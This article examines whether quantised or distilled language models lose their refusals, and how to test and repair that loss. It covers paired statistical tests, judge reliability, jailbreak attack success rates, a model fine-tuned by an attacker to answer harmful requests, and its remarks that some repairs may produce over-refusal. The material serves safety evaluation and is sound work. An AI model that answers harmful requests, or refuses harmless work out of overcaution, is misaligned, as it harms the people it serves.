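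Apps rarely use greedy decoding, so the tester should repeat the comparison at the app's own temperature, with several replies per prompt. Kaya did this with three replies from each version. For Llama-3.2-3B, the labels varied about as much across the build's replies as across the original's. The labels for the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B varied more than those for its original, so that build was less consistent as well as more compliant.

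Cutting replies short can distort the result. Kaya stopped each reply at 128 tokens, and 85% of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B's replies reached that limit. The judge and Kaya disagreed about 27.9% of the replies that reached the limit and 12.9% of those that ended before it.

### Why one changed answer proves little

A player could prove that the Atari 2600 port of *Donkey Kong* was missing something by playing to the end and finding only two stages. One harmful answer from a quantised model proves much less, even if the original model refused the same request.

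In Kaya's 8-bit controls, 3% to 10% of labels changed, but the overall rate did not shift significantly. Although this rounding is slight, only 8%, 35% and 7% of replies in the three models matched the original model's word for word.

A single answer still matters if its content is dangerous enough. A working recipe for a nerve agent is a reason to stop a release, however well the model does on average. But it is not evidence that quantisation caused the failure, because the original model may well produce the same recipe if asked again at a higher temperature.

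### Testing for a shift

In the jailbreak test of the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B, for example, 54 of the 400 prompts got a compliant reply only from the original model and 13 only from the 4-bit build. The build therefore complied with 41 fewer prompts, a drop of 10.3 percentage points.

The exact McNemar test calculates how surprising that split would be if rounding had no overall effect. It ignores the 333 unchanged prompts. Each of the other 67 would then be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, so the question is how often 67 tosses give a split at least as uneven as 54 to 13:

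p = 2 × [C(67,0) + C(67,1) + … + C(67,13)] / 2⁶⁷

C(67,k) is the number of ways to get exactly k heads in 67 tosses, and the 2 at the front covers uneven splits in either direction. The answer is about 0.00000045, or one in 2.2 million. With only ten changed labels, a split of nine to one would have a p-value of 2 × (1 + 10) / 1,024, or 0.021.

Using the same prompts for both versions makes the test much more precise. Kaya's 95% interval for this shift is 6.2 to 14.0 points, about 3.9 either way. If the two versions had answered separate sets of 400 prompts, the interval would have been about 6.7 points either way, because some of the difference could have come from one set being harder. Separate sets would have needed about three times as many prompts to reach the same precision.

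Testing many things at once produces false alarms. If a porter makes 20 independent comparisons and nothing has changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05. Kaya adjusted for this with the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. An 8-bit Llama build in llama.cpp complied 2.8 points less often than its original, with a p-value of 0.027. It was one of four comparisons, so the corrected value is 0.11, which is weak evidence of a real change. Hua and colleagues made far more comparisons, and correction reduced their share of significant changes in bias scores from 17.8% to 11.4%.

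### Showing that nothing important changed

Someone porting a model usually hopes to show that its refusals have not shifted. A non-significant result does not show this, because a test can be too small to detect a shift. A test with ten prompts, for example, would almost never produce a significant result.

Kaya ran into this problem while checking the method, when 150 prompts were too few to distinguish a close match from a large difference. Storing a build's rounded weights at full precision should leave its behaviour almost unchanged. But on the first 150 prompts, such a copy of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B shifted by +0.7 points, compared with +4.7 for the build itself. On all 562 prompts, the shifts were +4.8 and +6.2.

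An equivalence test starts with a margin, the largest shift that the porter is willing to accept. Kaya chose five points in either direction and required the whole 90% interval to lie inside that margin. If the shift is close to zero, the interval extends about this far on each side:

1.645 × √(churn / number of prompts)

The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B had 18.5% churn when Kaya supplied the start of a compliant reply. At that rate, the interval with 562 prompts extends 3.0 points each way, which fits inside the margin. With 150 prompts it extends 5.8 points, so the build would fail even if the measured shift were zero.

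The measured shift will rarely be exactly zero, so a reliable test needs some room to spare. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true shift is zero, the number of prompts should be about

(1.645 + 1.282)² × churn / margin²

The 1.282 allows a 10% chance, on each side, of failing to show that the shift is within the margin. With churn of 18.5% and a margin of 0.05, the formula gives about 630 prompts. For Qwen3-4B, whose churn was 8.0%, about 270 would be enough. If the build with 18.5% churn had a true shift of two points, the porter would need about 1,270 prompts to show that the shift was within five points.

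The chosen margin of five points may be too generous. On a service that receives 10,000 harmful requests a day, it allows up to 500 more harmful answers. A three-point margin would need about 1,760 prompts at the same churn.

Averages do not help with rare, severe failures. If none of 400 prompts gets a dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, because at that rate 400 prompts would produce no dangerous answers 5% of the time (0.9925⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If only 40 of the 400 prompts concern chemical weapons, the upper limit for that subject is about 7%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts on the subject, again with no dangerous answers. Asking the same 40 questions 75 times each would not be equivalent, because it would reveal little about other questions.

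### Checking the judge

A judge with the same error rates on both versions usually understates the shift between them. Suppose it catches 60% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If the true rate of harmful replies rises by 10 percentage points, the measured rate rises by 0.6 × 10 − 0.05 × 10, or 5.5 points. Kaya's figures suggest that the main judge caught only about half of the Qwen2.5-3B replies that Kaya considered harmful.

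The percentage of matching labels can make a judge look better than it is. If 90% of replies are harmless, a judge that calls everything harmless will be right 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement - agreement expected by chance) / (1 - agreement expected by chance)

Two people labelled 200 replies for Xu and colleagues without knowing which model or cache setting had produced them, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The judge agreed with the final labels on 94% of replies. The judge and the people each classed 66% of replies as refusals, so they would agree on 55% by chance (0.66² + 0.34²). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore about 0.86. Kaya's judge agreed with the human labels on 90% of replies from Qwen3-4B, but kappa was only 0.52 because harmful replies were so rare that chance agreement was high.

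Kaya decided in advance that a kappa below 0.60 would mean the judge had failed. The judge failed for two of the three models, so Kaya relied on the human labels for the main test. Labelling every pair on which the judge's labels differ, plus a random sample of the rest, keeps the work manageable, but the sample should be larger than Kaya's 50 pairs per model. Kaya planned to label another 100 such pairs if the judge failed, but did not do so.

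Errors that affect one version more than the other are worse, because they can create a shift or hide one. Xu and colleagues found a clear example in Llama 3.1 8B. Rounding only the keys in its cache to three bits turned 18 refusals into compliance, while rounding both keys and values turned only eight. On the 16 prompts that accounted for the gap, the first setting produced fluent harmful replies averaging 1,137 characters. The second produced garbled text averaging 76 characters, which the judge counted as refusals, so the more damaged model looked safer. A separate label for incoherent replies, like the one Kaya's judge had, avoids this mistake.

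A damaged build can also interfere with the judge directly. Some replies from Kaya's MXFP4 builds contained chat-template control markers, which a judge that is also a chat model might treat as the end of a turn. Kaya disabled the markers before passing the replies to the judge.

### How much to test for each kind of port

| Change | Test | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled student, or a model with layers removed | Full safety evaluation | The teacher or original, and a student's earlier version |
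| New weights at four bits or fewer | Paired comparison with an 8-bit control and several hundred prompts of each kind | The original |
| New weights at eight bits | Shorter paired check | The original |
| New cache format | Shorter paired check on the real server | The same weights with a 16-bit cache |
| New software or host | Shorter paired check through the finished app | The same model in the old software |
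| New temperature or system prompt | Several replies per prompt | The previous settings |

A full safety evaluation means the tests a developer would give a new model, including long conversations, attempts by experts to get dangerous information, and tasks using any tools available to the model. A student needs all of these because it is a different model from its teacher. A paired comparison measures only the behaviours its prompts bring out, and a student may have faults that nobody would think to look for in the teacher.

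The shorter check can use about 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. With churn of 10%, 100 prompts can reliably detect a shift of about nine percentage points. That sample is large enough to find a collapse like Qwen2.5-7B's with a 4-bit cache, but would usually miss a shift of four points. If the check finds a large change, or the product handles dangerous subjects, the porter should run the full paired comparison.

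A server's ordinary performance figures cannot replace this check. Xu and colleagues tested speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by having a smaller one draft text for it to approve. When the larger model, a Qwen, used a 4-bit cache, the refusal rate fell from 63.2% to zero. The server still produced 17 tokens a second and accepted 23.5% of the drafted tokens, which would not have alarmed an operator.

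### A 35-minute audit of the KV cache

Xu and colleagues also designed a faster audit for models with a rounded cache. It takes about 35 minutes on one graphics processor, and its main purpose is to find out why a model loses refusals and which repair might work:

1. Round the cache of one layer at a time, leaving the others at 16 bits, and send the model at least 50 prompts. The layer that loses the largest share of refusals is the critical layer.
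2. Count the layers that lose more than 10% and more than 20% of refusals on their own. Four or more above 20% suggest that refusal depends on many layers.
3. At the critical layer, compare one shared scale for all channels with a separate scale for each, using 20 prompts. Calculate the share of lost refusals that the separate scales recover.
4. Use that share and the number of sensitive layers to choose between finer scales, leaving some layers unrounded, or both.

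Xu and colleagues tried the audit on OLMo-2-7B, a model from a family they had not used to develop it. Layer 13 was the most sensitive, losing 10.7% of refusals with a shared scale and none with separate scales. The recovered share was 100%, which correctly predicted that finer scales would work well. But 10.7% was only about six refusals, and testing with the standard 20 prompts had shown no lost refusals, so the team had to use all 63 of its own prompts. Two other models needed 50. The researchers advise adding prompts whenever the uncertainty in the recovered share spans two recommendations.

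The boundaries between recommendations are also unreliable. For Qwen2.5-7B, the short audit gave a recovered share of 54.5%. In a larger test with 520 prompts, separate scales cut the refusals lost at the critical layer from 427 to 110, a recovered share of 74%. Xu and colleagues report that the larger tests led to the same recommendations, but their published rule sets a boundary at 70%, and only two layers were highly sensitive in the larger test. Applying the rule to these results would therefore have led to a recommendation of finer scales alone, and with those the model still lost 88.2% of its refusals at four bits.

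The shared scale in the first step is also harsher than the scaling most servers use, so the audit can raise false alarms. Qwen's last layer lost 56.3% of refusals in this test and none with the milder scaling. Most of the results come from simulations of a rounded cache, although a real server with an 8-bit cache lost far more refusals than the simulation predicted. The audit uses greedy decoding, and it would miss a rise in over-refusal because it counts only refusals that turn into compliance. It does not cover rounded weights. A porter who uses it still has to test the finished server with ordinary paired prompts.

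### What the law requires of developers

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. They can follow a voluntary code to help show that they comply. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) applies only to these providers, so it is unlikely to cover the small models in most quantisation audits. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. A general drop in refusals matters under the chapter mainly when it makes one of these more likely.

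Under the chapter, one model can have many versions, and a provider must assess all the versions that together create a systemic risk, including those in wide use. The assessment could therefore cover a popular 4-bit release from the provider itself, although the glossary's examples are versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. Providers must also run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They choose these points themselves and could include every new build.

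Another rule could reduce the testing of ports. A provider may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed if three conditions hold:

- The provider does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the risk.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not add to the risk.
- No known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

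A quantised or distilled model will often meet the second condition because it is slightly less capable. The third condition covers lost refusals only if they are known, and a provider that has not tested refusals may not know of any. The audits of the past two years make it harder to argue that such a loss is unforeseeable. The Code also calls for a wide safety margin when providers are uncertain.

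The status exempts signatories from some requirements. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have independent experts evaluate a model unless they have already shown that it is comparably safe, or cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that they need not publish summaries of their safety framework and model report for a comparably safe model. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker gives the example of Anthropic demonstrating the safety of its largest model, Opus, and applying similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku. Distillation results are a reason for caution here, since student models trained on a teacher's own refusals can still answer harmful requests several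 times as often as the teacher.

New York briefly had a law that explicitly covered distilled models. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to the law firm Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Hochul signed the Act on the understanding that the legislature would change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the Act would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

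The amended version, signed in March 2026, has no distillation clause. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that its new definition of a frontier model is almost identical to the one in California's law, which has been in force since January 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A student model now qualifies only if its own training passes that threshold, however capable its teacher was.

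A quantised frontier model is a different case, because rounding does not reduce the computing used to train it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Large developers decide for themselves when a modification is substantial, and must explain how in their published safety framework. The report must include the release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. It does not have to include refusal rates or the precision of the tested version. The state's new AI office can write further rules, so it could require these later.

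### Builds that nobody has to test

Developers who release their own quantised versions are best placed to test them, because they have the original model, the safety tests and the results. Some also train the model to tolerate rounding, but Kaya's study did not include builds of this kind. Ferrara writes that people rarely re-evaluate compressed builds, and proposes that every published evaluation name the precision and configuration of the version it tested, which would take little effort.

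That would still leave out the many builds that come from third parties. New York defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, which excludes a volunteer who rounds the weights of someone else's model and uploads the result. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them, but ordinary quantisation involves no training. In Europe, the Code binds only the providers who sign it. It encourages them to cooperate with people who modify their models, but does not require those people to test anything.

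Capcom could keep a faulty port of *Ultra Street Fighter IV* out of its own tournaments. The developer of an open model has no such control over the builds strangers upload, but it could make them easier to test by publishing a fixed set of prompts with the original's labels, the judge and the exact settings. A porter could then run only the new build, which would help people whose computers lack the memory to run the original. Kaya has published the labels for every prompt but withheld the replies because many are harmful.

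## Can a port keep or regain the original's safety behaviour?

Researchers can make a port give far fewer harmful answers, often with under two hours of computing and a small loss of ability. It is less certain that these methods restore the original's behaviour, because the tests mostly count harmful answers and leave out over-refusal.

### Training the original before anyone ports it

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to make a model's refusals withstand small changes to its weights. Their method has three steps:

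1. Train the model for 100 steps on 800 safety examples in the ordinary way.
2. Disturb one layer at a time, with random noise and by quantising it, to find the layers where this weakens safety most.
3. Train those layers for ten more steps with a method that tests disturbed copies of the model.

In the last step, the program picks a random pattern of changes to the weights, v, and measures the model's error on the safety examples, f, after adding a small amount of the pattern and after subtracting it. If θ stands for the weights and β for the amount, the update follows

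g = v × [f(θ + βv) - f(θ - βv)] / 2β

With β = 0.001 and errors of 1.002 and 1.000, the fraction is 1, so training moves the weights slightly opposite to v. Because the program measures only disturbed weights, it favours settings where nearby versions of the model are also safe.

The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B on HarmBench, in percent. The last two rows are alternative versions of the final step.

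| Version | Full precision | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7 | 21.0 | 25.7 |
| After ordinary safety training | 6.7 | 9.0 | 14.7 |
| Ten more steps, selected layers | 7.0 | 9.0 | 12.3 |
| Ten more steps, all layers | 6.7 | 6.7 | 14.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training. Judging by the percentages, the test used 300 prompts, so the largest further gain with 4-bit weights, from 9.0% to 6.7%, amounts to seven prompts. Selecting layers helped in one 4-bit setting but not in the other. The special steps do seem to help, because ten more steps of ordinary training lowered the average attack success rate by less than they did.

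The extra steps took two and a half minutes, after 19 minutes of ordinary training. But over the whole procedure, the build with 4-bit weights fell from an average of 65.3% to 62.2% on 11 standard tasks, a larger loss than rounding alone caused in the original.

A model protected against random noise may still be vulnerable to the rounding errors in some builds. In Kaya's experiments, random errors had little average effect on compliance, while real rounding errors of the same size shifted it.

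### Changing what the quantiser aims for

Most quantisers try to reproduce the original's outputs, with no special weight on refusal. Wee and colleagues add a safety signal, the contrastive alignment loss, which compares the build with both the original and the base model from before its chat and safety training:

loss = KL(original, build) - 0.75 × KL(base, build)

The first term makes the build more like the original, using the 500 tokens to which the original assigns the highest probability. The second makes it less like the base model, using the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the base model and the original.

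Suppose the original model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well", and the base model assigns them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The table compares three possible builds.

| Build | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Well" | KL from original | KL from base | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.91 | -0.69 |
| More compliant | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.61 | -0.43 |
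| More likely to refuse | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.46 | -1.05 |

In this example, a quantiser that minimised only the KL divergence from the original would select the more compliant build over the one that refuses more. The contrastive loss reverses that choice, as intended, but it is also lower for the build that refuses more (-1.41) than for an exact copy (-0.91). This contradicts Wee and colleagues' argument that an exact copy gives the lowest possible loss when the two terms have equal weight.

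The quantiser can overshoot only to a limited extent, because it learns ways of rescaling and rotating the numbers that would cancel out if nothing were rounded, and so affect only the rounding errors. The calibration text is 128 samples from Wikipedia. Quantising Llama 2 7B took about 26 minutes, compared with 22 for the same method without the safety signal, and the finished build runs no slower. The porter also needs the base model, which developers of open models often publish.

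The main results come from SafetyBench. The 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B build described earlier scored 60.1, which was 2.6 points above the best rival method. The gains were smaller for Llama 2 7B (48.9 to 49.7) and Qwen2-7B (66.5 to 66.8). Llama 3.1's gain probably overstates the method's benefit, because small changes to the settings moved its score by a point or more, and Wee and colleagues chose the settings that scored best on that model.

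SafetyBench, though, is a poor test of refusal. The most relevant evidence for the method comes from written replies to harmful requests, which Wee and colleagues tested only for Qwen2-7B. Their build of that model had the best combination of SafetyBench score and resistance to attack.

### Using quantisation to undo earlier damage

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, start with a model that has already lost refusals. A company might fine-tune a chat model for a particular job, weaken its refusals in the process, and then quantise it for release. Q-realign uses that last stage to restore them:

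1. Run 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts through the original chat model. At each layer, find a boundary that separates the internal states produced by the two kinds of prompt.
2. Run 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts through the fine-tuned model, and adjust the quantiser's settings one layer at a time. The settings rescale and shift the signals and limit the range of the weights.
3. For harmless prompts, choose settings that keep the layer's output close to its previous value. For harmful ones, choose settings that push the internal state further onto the harmful side of the boundary.

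The penalty for a harmful prompt is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the state's position relative to the boundary. The penalty is 2.13 at z = -2, on the wrong side, 0.69 at the boundary and 0.13 at z = 2. It is meant to make the later layers process harmful requests as harmful, which should lead to a refusal.

In the main comparison, 10% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. The table shows the results after 8-bit quantisation, with accuracy measured on MMLU.

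| Model | Harmful answers before (%) | After (%) | Accuracy before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.2 | 8.7 | 48.3 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4 | 5.8 | 74.3 | 72.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1 | 4.0 | 68.8 | 66.5 |

Restoring a model with seven billion weights took 7 GB of memory and about 40 minutes on a single gaming graphics card. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same model needed 28 GB even with LoRA.

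These results do not show that the method prevents damage from coarse rounding, since 8-bit rounding usually does little damage. With 4-bit weights, Llama gave harmful answers more often, at 13.6%, and its accuracy fell to 45.4%. When Tan and colleagues also rounded the signals between layers to four bits, harmful answers dropped to 2.9%, the lowest figure in that comparison. But accuracy was 28.4%, close to guessing on a four-option test, and the text was often incoherent, so they rightly dismiss that safety score as meaningless.

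### Patching a finished build

Q-resafe, the repair method that Chen and colleagues propose alongside their safety audit, works on a build that someone has already quantised:

1. Send the same prompts to the original and the build, and always label the original's reply as the better one.
2. Score each weight by multiplying it by the slope of the model's error with respect to that weight, ignoring the sign. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2 scores 0.1.
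3. Use preference training to make the original's replies more likely, changing only the 60% of weights with the highest scores.
4. Round the changes to the build's number format, and recalculate the scores every 1,000 steps.

With harmless training text, the patched 4-bit Llama 2 7B had an attack success rate of 1.8%, close to the original's 0.3% and far below the rates of the unpatched builds. Gemma's rate was 10.1%, compared with 9.2% for its original. The repair was less complete for Llama at two bits, where the rate was 12.4%, and at four bits when the training text included ten harmful examples, where it was 13.5%.

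Chen and colleagues say that patching only the weights most important to safety protects the model's other abilities. But when they tested patching different shares of the weights in a 4-bit Llama, the results suggested the opposite.

| Weights patched (%) | Attack success rate (%) | GPU hours | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 60 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 13.9 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
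| 0 | 42.2 | none | 6.4 |

Patching every weight gave the best safety and the best answers. Patching only selected weights saved time, which matters to a porter with one graphics card, but the table shows no evidence that it protected the model's ability. The patched build scored 7.1 on MT-Bench and the original scored 6.65, which suggests that the training did more than restore what rounding had removed.

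Wee and colleagues object that Q-resafe needs extra curated data and mixed precision, which keeps some weights at a higher precision than the rest and so loses part of the saving from quantisation. The objection about data is partly fair, because the method needs extra prompts and a training stage, but the original model generates the preferred replies, so nobody has to label them by hand.

The objection about mixed precision applies most clearly to Q-resafe's training-free version for AWQ, which keeps the important weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to four. In one test, this version lowered the attack success rate of a 4-bit Llama to 25.0%, the same as the original's. But if it kept the main version's default share of weights, 60%, at 16 bits, the build would average 11.2 bits per weight. An ordinary 8-bit build would be smaller and would often need no repair. The main version rounds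 its changes to the same format as the build, and its 4-bit Llama is 3.5 GB, compared with 2.8 GB for two of the unpatched builds. Wee and colleagues did not run Q-resafe, so they based their criticism on its design, not on a comparison of results.

### Cleaner data and separate teachers for distillation

The simplest repair for distillation is to remove harmful examples from the training data. Zhang and colleagues did this by keeping only o1-mini's simple refusals, which made two of their three students safer than they had been before distillation. The filtering takes little effort, but the students still lost some mathematical ability. Zhang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. Giving a student only refusals to copy could also teach it to refuse too much, and their safety test could not detect this because it contains only harmful prompts.

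A student that has to learn a skill as well as refusals may do better with two teachers. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, test this on models that an attacker has fine-tuned to perform a useful task and also to answer harmful requests. The repair works as follows:

1. Make a copy of the compromised model to serve as the student.
2. Use the original model as the safety teacher and the compromised model as the task teacher, and keep both unchanged.
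3. For each harmful prompt, train the student to match the safety teacher's token probabilities. For each task example, train it to match the task teacher's.

The loss compares the teacher's 50 most likely tokens individually and treats the rest as one group. Despite the paper's title, the published algorithm trains on stored examples, whereas in on-policy distillation the student normally writes its own replies and learns from the teacher's assessment of them.

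With the chat template, Llama 2 7B's attack success rate fell from 62.1% to 2.4%, and its accuracy at writing database queries rose from 61.1% to 62.6%. This took 1,500 examples and about 15 minutes. In a related experiment, removing the task teacher cut accuracy from 60.7% to 56.3% but barely changed the attack success rate, so that teacher mainly preserved task accuracy. With 3,250 examples, the attack success rate was 9.3%, so more data did not always help.

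Guo and colleagues warn that the repair weakens under a different template. This looks less like a failure of the repair when the results are compared with the original's. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Version | Chat template | Plain template | Attacker's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.7 | 18.6 | 0.9 |
| Repaired | 2.4 | 19.7 | 0.9 |

The repaired model is weak with the plain template because the original was too. This is the closest any of these methods has come to matching an original's pattern of behaviour. The result also depends on the template used for the repair. After a repair with the plain template, the model gave harmful answers to 35.6% of prompts in the chat format, and using more than four times as much data reduced this only to 26.0%.

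The student here was the same size as its teachers, so the experiment did not test whether a much smaller student could learn both sets of behaviour equally well.

### Has the original's behaviour come back?

All these teams except Wee and colleagues, who relied mainly on SafetyBench, judged safety by the share of harmful prompts that got harmful answers. None of their main results includes an over-refusal rate. Their ability tests cannot substitute for one, because a model is unlikely to refuse a database query or a mathematics problem.

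Several of these methods could cause over-refusal. The contrastive loss can reward a build for refusing more than the original, and Q-realign pushes internal states towards the harmful side without using harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Q-resafe has a better safeguard in principle, because it trains the build to prefer the original's reply on every prompt, including harmless ones, but a porter would still have to measure the result.

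Counts of harmful answers can be unreliable for a badly damaged build. When Liu and colleagues rounded both the weights and the signals of Qwen2-7B to four bits, its perplexity rose from 7.6 to 3,232. One judge found harmful answers to none of the prompts, another found them to 72%, and a search for refusal phrases counted every reply as a successful attack. A repair that appears to improve such a model may only have changed the kind of nonsense it writes.

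The evidence is also not independent, because every result for these six methods comes from the team that proposed the method. None of the papers reruns another's complete method. Liu and colleagues did try Q-resafe's scoring formula to choose layers for their own training. This gave an attack success rate of 11.3% on the Llama build with 4-bit weights, compared with 9.0% for their own choice of layers. But this tested only one part of Q-resafe, and the two papers share an author and a laboratory.

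Older repairs show why outside tests matter. RESTA adds a "safety vector" to a model's weights. In Guo and colleagues' tests, attacks on the repaired model succeeded 6.3% of the time when the repair and the attack both used Llama's chat template. When the repair used the plain template instead, attacks under that template succeeded 53.1% of the time, and the model lost most of its skill at database queries. Guo and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but a porter could easily make the same mismatch by accident.

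A porter whose 4-bit build has lost refusals can first make and test a build in a different format, which is simpler than repair. Kaya's builds of Qwen2.5-3B show that changing the format can be enough to avoid a shift. Repair makes more sense when every suitable format fails, or when the damage came from fine-tuning or distillation, because a new file format would not remove it.

Restoring a game was easier to verify than repairing a model. Players could list everything that the Sega CD version of *Final Fight* brought back, even if such a list missed its slower attacks. No such list exists for a repaired model, whose attack success rate can return to the original's while it refuses a different set of requests. These papers compare overall rates without reporting which individual answers changed.
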